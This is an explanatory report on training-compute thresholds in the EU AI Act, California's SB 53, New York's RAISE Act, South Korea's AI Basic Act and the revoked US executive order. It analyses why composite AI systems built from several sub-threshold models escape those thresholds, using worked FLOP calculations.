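# Training-compute thresholds and AI systems assembled from many sub-threshold models

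## What do compute thresholds measure, and what is a composite system?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places extra duties on the developer of an AI model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26, as did a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. All three were written to apply to one model at a time. But many AI products combine several models, and each can stay below the threshold even when their combined training compute exceeds it. Whether a compute threshold can apply to such a group depends on what regulators count and where they draw the boundary between models.

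### Counting operations

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and predicts the next token. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the real next token and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations performed during its training.

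This total, measured in FLOP, is easily confused with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses Nvidia's A100 as an example, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need more than 50,000 A100s running for a week.

For language models there is a simple estimate of the total:

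C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations needed to train on a single token. As the token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. The computer then works backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the computer has to work out how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. That adds 4 operations, for a total of 6 per parameter per token.

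The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with input length, usually a small share of the total in large models. It also needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, single networks that send each token through only some of their parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute of open models, counts only the parameters active for each token.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula. In one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers may instead start from their hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods across 23 estimates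 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and found an average gap of about 1.4 times. That gap is small compared with the factor of ten between the thresholds.

### Why compute stands in for capability

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a stand-in for that. The link between the two rests on empirical regularities known as scaling laws. These describe a network's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text (lower is better). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

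L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls toward the floor. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their curve without a floor, found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11 percent. The gain is small, but it was steady across more than six orders of magnitude, so developers could predict what a larger run would achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model. The slope can differ between settings, and no theorem guarantees that the trend will continue.

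Lower loss is also not the same as solving more problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects test scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing model versions and adds its own evaluations of another 2,000. For each amount of compute spent on pre-training (the large first run on general text), it estimates the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. On four of the six benchmarks, this boundary stayed nearly the same from one generation of open models to the next. In mathematics it kept rising, so each generation could reach higher scores with the same compute. At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU line, the estimated attainable score was 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute therefore still helps predict the highest attainable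 scores on many tasks, but any fixed compute threshold for mathematical ability goes out of date.

The other advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training. They have to reserve chips and money for a large run in advance, so they know roughly how much compute it will use, whereas capability tests need a model to test. The European Commission expects developers to make their estimate before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate reaches the threshold. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but notes that it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can work out fairly easily.

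### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to a regulator. It roughly tracks risk. It is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training begins. It is hard to reduce without also making the model less capable. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's inner details. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26.

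Their conclusion is more modest than this list might suggest. They want regulators to use the threshold only as an initial filter, which picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then settle which safeguards a particular model needs. Their reasoning is that a crude measure should trigger only fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the government and running tests, while costly and lasting requirements call for a better measure. They point to similar filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. (Nobody supposes that the 45-millionth user makes a platform dangerous.)

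Heim and Koessler also concede that compute is "only a very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They acknowledge that some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it will be dangerous, and that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. They also accept that the case for the threshold weakens if scaling laws stop holding.

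Some of that weakening came quickly. In the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened. Developers now gain more from letting a model reason at length when it answers, from training on data generated by other models, and from self-play, in which a model practices against itself. The study still recommends compute thresholds, but specifically for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time.

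The difficulty of circumventing a compute threshold needs close examination when models are used in groups. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a less capable model. This applies to each model alone and does not establish what the group can do together. The cost argument has a similar gap, because a firm that trains four models just under the threshold has spent several times what any one of them would suggest.

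### Models, systems and composite systems

In ordinary terms, a model is the trained network and a system is what people use. After reviewing academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, models are likewise essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. An AI agent, meaning a program that uses a model to pursue a goal over several steps, will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as an AI system, according to the European Commission's help desk for the Act.

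The boundary between a model and a system is less clear than these definitions suggest. Sun and colleagues found that definitions of "AI model" are sparse, and that many define a model only by its relation to a system. In a footnote, Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights (the parameters) and source code, and "system" for everything beyond that, including calls to other models. Under the standard argument for compute thresholds, then, cooperation between models already falls outside what the threshold measures.

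A composite system is an AI system in which several separately trained models work together. In one common design, an orchestrator, which can be a program or a model, divides a task among specialists and combines their results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how such a system could write a financial report that none of its four agents could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends, and agent A turns the results into a summary.

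In a pooled system, often called an ensemble, every model answers the same question, and their answers are combined by a simple rule such as averaging the predictions or taking a majority vote. This helps because separately trained models tend to make somewhat different mistakes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested ensembles of small models trained on only 200 million tokens. The best ensemble beat the best single model trained without the paper's added regularization by over 9 percent on average across three question-answering benchmarks.

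The loosest arrangement is a market, in which agents with different owners find one another, buy services and pass work along, with no one in charge of the whole. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, make this easier by letting an agent use a tool or another agent without custom software for each connection. Real products can mix these designs. For example, a specialist under an orchestrator may itself be an ensemble, or may buy help from an outside agent.

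### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues conjecture that such arrangements could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general capability may first appear across a network of less capable agents, none of which has it individually. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will first appear as one very capable system from one developer, who can test it and add safeguards before release.

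The argument starts with AI's uneven skills. A model can reason at an expert level on one problem and fail at something trivial, and the software built around a model for one purpose often makes it worse at others. Agents with different strengths can fill each other's gaps, much as a research institute handles problems that no single employee could. Businesses also have a financial reason to use several models, because the most capable one costs more than most jobs justify. They buy cheaper specialized models and put effort into routing each task to the right one. How far such networks develop depends on the cost of connecting agents. If it stays high, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to remain sparse and a composite system to become less likely.

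This is a hypothesis about the future, and the paper offers no experiment to support it. Single models might also improve so fast that one of them becomes general before any network does. Still, the scenario is awkward for a rule that applies to one training run at a time. A compute threshold warns regulators when a developer plans or trains a model, but a patchwork might become much more capable later, when someone introduces a better orchestrator, without any large training run. It might also have no single developer to notify a regulator. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not recognize a patchwork AGI right away, and they suggest watching for tasks that a group of agents routinely solves but no member can solve alone.

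The models in a composite system need not all be small. If one exceeds the threshold, its developer has the usual duties for that model. The rules leave a gap when every model is below the threshold, or when the danger comes from the combination. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) makes the related criticism that compute rules in general treat the trained model as the unit of regulation, while capability increasingly comes from the software around the model and from computation spent after training.

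### Four models below the line

Suppose a composite system contains four language models, each with 70 billion parameters and each trained on 15 trillion tokens. One is the orchestrator, and the other three search for information, read documents and write code. Each model was trained separately from scratch, shares no parameters with the others and was not trained on their outputs. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for each model, or 63 percent of the EU threshold. Training all four took 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times the threshold.

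The example needs larger models for the 10^26 thresholds, so a second version uses four models, each with 400 billion parameters and trained on 16 trillion tokens.

| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per model | 70 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens per model | 15 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Training compute per model | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Sum for four models | 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP |
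| Threshold for comparison | 10^25 | 10^26 |

Each model in the larger set already exceeds the EU's threshold by itself, so that set is useful only for the 10^26 rules. The sizes are realistic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the largest had a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Each model would remain under the threshold in its column even if the true figures were 1.4 times higher, which is the gap that Erben and colleagues found between the two methods of estimation.

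A single model of 140 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens uses 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP, the same training compute as the four smaller models combined. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with that much compute has high-impact capabilities, but none of the four smaller models reaches the threshold on its own. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent held at this scale, the single model's loss would be about 7 percent lower than that of a model trained with a quarter of the compute.

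## Which laws use a compute threshold, and what does each attach to?

Every compute threshold attaches a number of operations to a legal term, such as "model", "training run", "computing cluster" or "AI system". For a product built from several models, the choice of term often matters more than the number. As of December 2026, such thresholds apply in the European Union, California and South Korea, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government previously had one for less than fifteen months.

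### The EU's line for general-purpose models

The EU uses one compute threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and another, a hundred times higher, to presume that the model poses systemic risk. Only the higher threshold appears in the AI Act itself. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model without a compute figure, as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications.

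That definition gives a developer nothing to calculate, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a working test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The figure is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the Act's recitals treat a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

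The test is only indicative, and the European Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech passes the numerical test but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The emphasis is on language because a model that generates it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which allows the model to do more tasks than any other kind of output would. A chess program or a weather model fails the test regardless of its training compute.

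All four models in the smaller example set are well inside this category, at 63 times the 10^23 line. The European Commission treats code as a form of text, so the coding specialist qualifies unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The rules still apply if the company keeps the four models inside one product and never sells them separately. According to the Commission's help desk, a company places a model on the market even by using it internally, if the model is essential to a product or service it offers to others in the EU.

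The provider must therefore meet the Act's basic duties for each of the four models. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Under certain conditions, providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. None of these duties requires the provider to test whether a model is dangerous.

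### The systemic-risk presumption

The Act's safety duties attach to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes all amendments up to July 27, 2026. This provision is worded in the singular, referring to one model and "its training".

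The provider of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack. The exemptions for open-source models do not apply to such models.

The Commission may also impose these duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP by designating it as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII, and the help desk notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Both are common in composite systems, so a capable orchestrator might be a candidate for designation even at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But Articles 51 and 52 allow the Commission to designate only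 a general-purpose AI model, not the four-model system as a whole.

### Notification, rebuttal and the error margin

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline can therefore fall before training has finished or even started. The Commission expects the notification to give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and to explain how the provider estimated it.

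A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep tracking compute for as long as it develops the model, since later training adds to the total. Each of the four smaller models is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so its developer could add another 59 percent of the original training compute before reaching it.

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can contest the classification in the same notification. It bears the burden of showing that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, for instance with test scores below those of the most advanced models. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and does not tie "most advanced" to any fixed level of ability. A model that would have been among the leaders in one year may therefore have a good case the next. The provider cannot rely on safety measures, because in the Commission's view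 a well-guarded model still poses the underlying risk.

The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. A provider whose model was designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The European Commission's *Article 52* page also sets out the Commission's duty to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

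Estimates of compute are rarely exact, and the Commission accepts any method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If a provider reports R, the true value C should satisfy:

0.7 × R ≤ C ≤ 1.3 × R

For a model reported at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, this margin gives a range from about 4.4 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24, all of it below the threshold. The true figure could exceed 10^25 only if the reported value were above about 7.7 × 10^24. Even if all four models in the example were at the bottom of the range, together they would have taken about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold. But no EU rule requires adding the four models' compute together, because of how the EU distinguishes one model from another.

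### Enforcement, and what the 2026 amendments left alone

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. Its powers, which it lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, include demanding information, accessing a model to evaluate it, requiring a provider to reduce risks, and ordering it to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

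The AI Office, the Commission department that does this work, sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. Other providers received only the general questions, so the 10^25 threshold already affects what the AI Office asks a company.

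Days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. The amendment mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring and law enforcement. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. In the adopted text, the changes to Article 3 concern safety components and company sizes. The definition of a general-purpose model and Articles 51 and 52 are unchanged.

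One amendment affects composite systems, though it doesn't concern compute. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise an AI system when the same provider or group of companies developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. If one company trained all four models in the example and sold the finished product, the AI Office would supervise the product too. It could then examine the system and all of its parts, but would still have no compute total to act on. A startup that assembled four models from other companies would usually answer to a national authority instead, under the division of work in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

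### The revoked US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and safety test results.

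The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at the 989 trillion operations per second that the European Commission assumes for each chip.

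This cluster limit could have applied to a company whose models all fell below the 10^26 limit. The four larger example models took 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP each, and a cluster of exactly the reportable size, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could train all four in about 44 days. A company that owned such a cluster would have had to report it to the government, but the report would have covered only the machines. The company could also have avoided reporting by training the models more slowly on a smaller cluster.

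In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that had carried out a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The proposal kept a threshold for computing clusters but raised its network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Applying the threshold to a training run instead of a model could have mattered for a model trained in stages. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later another 4 × 10^25 for further training, the model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither stage would exceed the threshold by itself. Commerce defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, so it might have treated both stages as one run, but the wording was open to dispute. Four models trained separately would have been four runs on either reading.

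The proposal never became final. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order, including the instruction behind the rule. Another executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which companies give the government early access to their top models. That framework is officially voluntary, so it does not restore a binding compute threshold. In early November, according to the news site The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is unclear whether compute is used to select the models.

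### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) adopted the 10^26 figure. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives three linked definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

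Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage through certain kinds of incident. They must summarize their risk assessments in their transparency reports and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Only large frontier developers face the statute's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

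The revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained only the four larger example models, and never started a bigger one, would have no duties under SB 53. The law combines affiliated companies' revenue, so a developer cannot avoid the heavier duties by splitting itself into subsidiaries, but it has no similar provision for a developer that splits its compute among several models.

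The only combinations SB 53 mentions are those of a model with "other software". Under the law, a developer deploys a frontier model if it makes the model available for others to combine with their software. Harm from such a combination falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. Both provisions assume that the combination includes a frontier model.

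The whistleblower section is broader because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models generally, including those trained with under 10^26 operations. It protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger, but their employer must still be a frontier developer. If a company had trained one frontier model and also sold a system built from four smaller ones, an employee in such a role could report a catastrophic risk from that system with legal protection, even though the company would not have to publish a transparency report about it.

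By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Heim and Koessler claim both advantages for compute, so the criteria favor keeping a measure like it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but the final law leaves any change to the legislature. In the statute's opening findings, the legislature also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

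### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum described the bill while it awaited the governor's decision. That version applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The spending test was unusual because it added compute costs across a developer's models. But it counted only the cost of training frontier models, so models below the frontier-model threshold would have added nothing to the total, however many there were.

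Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, which it did in 2026. The amended act follows SB 53 closely. It uses the 10^26 figure for frontier models and replaces the spending test with a $500 million revenue test. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties are now at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

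### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies its threshold to AI systems rather than models. Article 32 imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by decree. The decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

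The Korean threshold applies to a system, so it leaves more room than the others for counting several models together. The four larger example models would exceed 10^26 FLOP if a regulator added up the training compute of every model in the system. Article 32 does not require that reading, and it gives no method for counting a system whose models were trained separately, perhaps by different companies. The ministry could equally assess each model separately. Even if it added them up, the decree's other conditions would still have to be met.

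### The thresholds compared

The table sets out each instrument as it stands in December 2026. The last column covers only what the texts contain on combining models.

| Instrument | Threshold and what it attaches to | Main duties | Status | Combinations of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose line | 10^23 FLOP; a model that generates language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Duties apply since August 2025; the figure itself is not binding | No rule for separate models that work together |
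| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP; a general-purpose AI model | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | The guidelines cover merged weights, but not separate models that work together |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data; a model | Reports on training plans, weights and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 | None |
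| US Executive Order 14110, hardware | 10^20 operations per second; a computing cluster | Reports on location and total power | Revoked January 2025 | None, but it counts connected machines together |
| US Commerce Department proposal | 10^26 operations; a training run (with a separate cluster limit) | Quarterly reports | Never final | None |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; a foundation model. Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; a risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 | Only a model with "other software" |
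| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations; a frontier model, with a $500 million revenue test for its developer | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No sum across separate models |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP plus other conditions; an AI system | Risk management, incident monitoring, reports to the ministry | In force since January 2026; grace period for fines | None, though "system" could include several models |

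## Why is the compute of separate models not added together?

Training the four models in the smaller example set took a total of 2.52 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times the EU threshold. A product that joins them through an orchestrator still triggers none of the duties that apply above the threshold. The AI Act doesn't forbid adding the four figures, but the sum has no legal effect because the threshold applies to each model separately, and an orchestrator doesn't turn four models into one. The European Commission's guidelines do not discuss such a product, so this conclusion is an inference from the Act and the guidelines together.

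### What the orchestrator changes

Suppose a user asks the product which of two companies is more likely to default on its debts. The orchestrator writes a search request in ordinary text and sends it to the search model. It then passes the results to the document reader, gets a calculation from the coding model, and writes the answer. Each model still uses the parameters it had at the end of its own training. Connecting the models took software work but no training, and removing the connections would leave the same four models as before.

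Each of the 2.52 × 10^25 operations therefore belongs to one of four training runs, and each run changed the parameters of one model. No model's training used the whole amount.

### The argument from the AI Act's wording

Article 51(2), as given on the European Commission's page, presumes high-impact capabilities in "a general-purpose AI model" when the compute used for "its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. "Its" refers to that one model, and the orchestrator and each specialist have a count of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Lawyers often read a singular noun as covering the plural too, but here that would only allow several models to be classified at once if each exceeded the threshold, and would not require adding their compute together.

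The Act also has a separate term for the finished product, "general-purpose AI system". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as an AI system that is "based on a general-purpose AI model" and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. A product that contains several models is still a system. The Commission's help-desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* refers to "at least" one general-purpose model in its description of agents, so the description also covers agents with several.

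According to Recital 97, as the European Commission explains in its guidelines, the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply after a company builds a model into a system, in addition to any rules for the system. This makes sense only if the model remains a separate model after integration, so each of the four models in the example keeps its own documentation and compute figure.

Finally, the Act sets no compute threshold for systems. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) call the general-purpose AI system an underdeveloped category with few substantive provisions. One requires providers of such systems to cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems on them, and another concerns supervision. Meyers et al. note that an agent can contain "a set of models" and that the Act has no equivalent of "systemic risk" for identifying the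 most worrying agents. They also say that applying the compute threshold to agents would not meaningfully show which ones pose systemic risks. The think tank CERRE published the paper, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the EU regulates models, but readers can confirm in the Act itself that it sets no threshold for systems.

The missing threshold matters most after a serious incident. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no specific duty to report such incidents. If the four-model product contributed to a death, and its use did not make it a high-risk system, only the system's provider would have a duty to report. That duty comes from the EU's general product safety rules and applies when the provider has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety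 or fundamental rights.

The models' compute is not added together even if one company is responsible for all four. A company could become responsible by accident. Under the guidelines, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, a company that builds it into a system for the EU market becomes the model's provider. A startup that did this with four models would be the provider of all four. It would have to meet the basic duties for each one, but each model would still have its own total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

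### SB 53 and the revoked executive order

California's SB 53 and the revoked Executive Order 14110 likewise base their 10^26 thresholds on the compute with which a model "was trained." The order also defined an AI model as a component of an information system, which made it fairly clear that four connected models were four components.

SB 53 distinguishes models from systems less clearly. AGORA's copy of the statute defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly how the EU defines an AI system. A lawyer could therefore argue that in California the whole four-model product is one AI model. Under that argument, if the product is also general enough to be a foundation model, the 1.54 × 10^26 operations used to train the larger set would make it a frontier model.

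This is hard to defend under the law's counting rule, which includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The four-model product had no single original run. Even if connecting the three specialists counted as a material modification of the orchestrator, the rule would add only the computing used to connect them, which was almost none. The legislature also found that models behind the frontier may need further legislation, which suggests that it did not think it had already covered them. This interpretation comes from comparing SB 53's clauses, not from a court or a state agency.

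The table applies each law to the version of the example that fits its threshold. It assumes the company has trained no other large models.

| Law | Set of models | Compute per model | Sum for four | Result for the orchestrated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25) | Smaller | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.52 × 10^25 | No systemic-risk presumption; basic duties for each model |
| US Executive Order 14110 (10^26, revoked) | Larger | 3.84 × 10^25 | 1.54 × 10^26 | No report on the models; perhaps one on the computing cluster |
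| California SB 53 (10^26) | Larger | 3.84 × 10^25 | 1.54 × 10^26 | No frontier model, so no duties |
| New York RAISE Act (10^26, from January 2027) | Larger | 3.84 × 10^25 | 1.54 × 10^26 | No frontier model, so no duties |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (10^26) | Larger | 3.84 × 10^25 | 1.54 × 10^26 | Unclear, because the threshold applies to a system |

These results are interpretations of the legal texts, and no regulator has announced them. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There are also serious arguments for counting compute more broadly.

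### Could "model" cover the whole assembly?

One of these arguments starts from the Commission's broad use of the word "model". In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that techniques such as distillation and weight merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats a model as the same model throughout its lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run and includes any later development by the provider, before or after release. On this view, connecting a model to three others might be one more stage in its development.

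The Commission's test starts a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, so four models trained from scratch have four lifecycles. The test prevents a provider from splitting one model's training into stages and counting each stage as a new model, but no equivalent test covers models that a company trains side by side.

The lifecycle argument would be stronger if the company had carried out only one pre-training run, of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and then made all four models by fine-tuning the result in four different ways, with 10^24 FLOP each. A regulator could argue that the four are one model with a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. The company would reply that fine-tuning the coding model did nothing for the search model, so each model's total is 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not settle this. They refer to different "stages" of a model's development, which fits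 a sequence better than parallel branches.

### Recital 111 and capability-enhancing activities

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page has the wording that best supports adding up the compute. It says that cumulative training compute includes compute used for "activities and methods" intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

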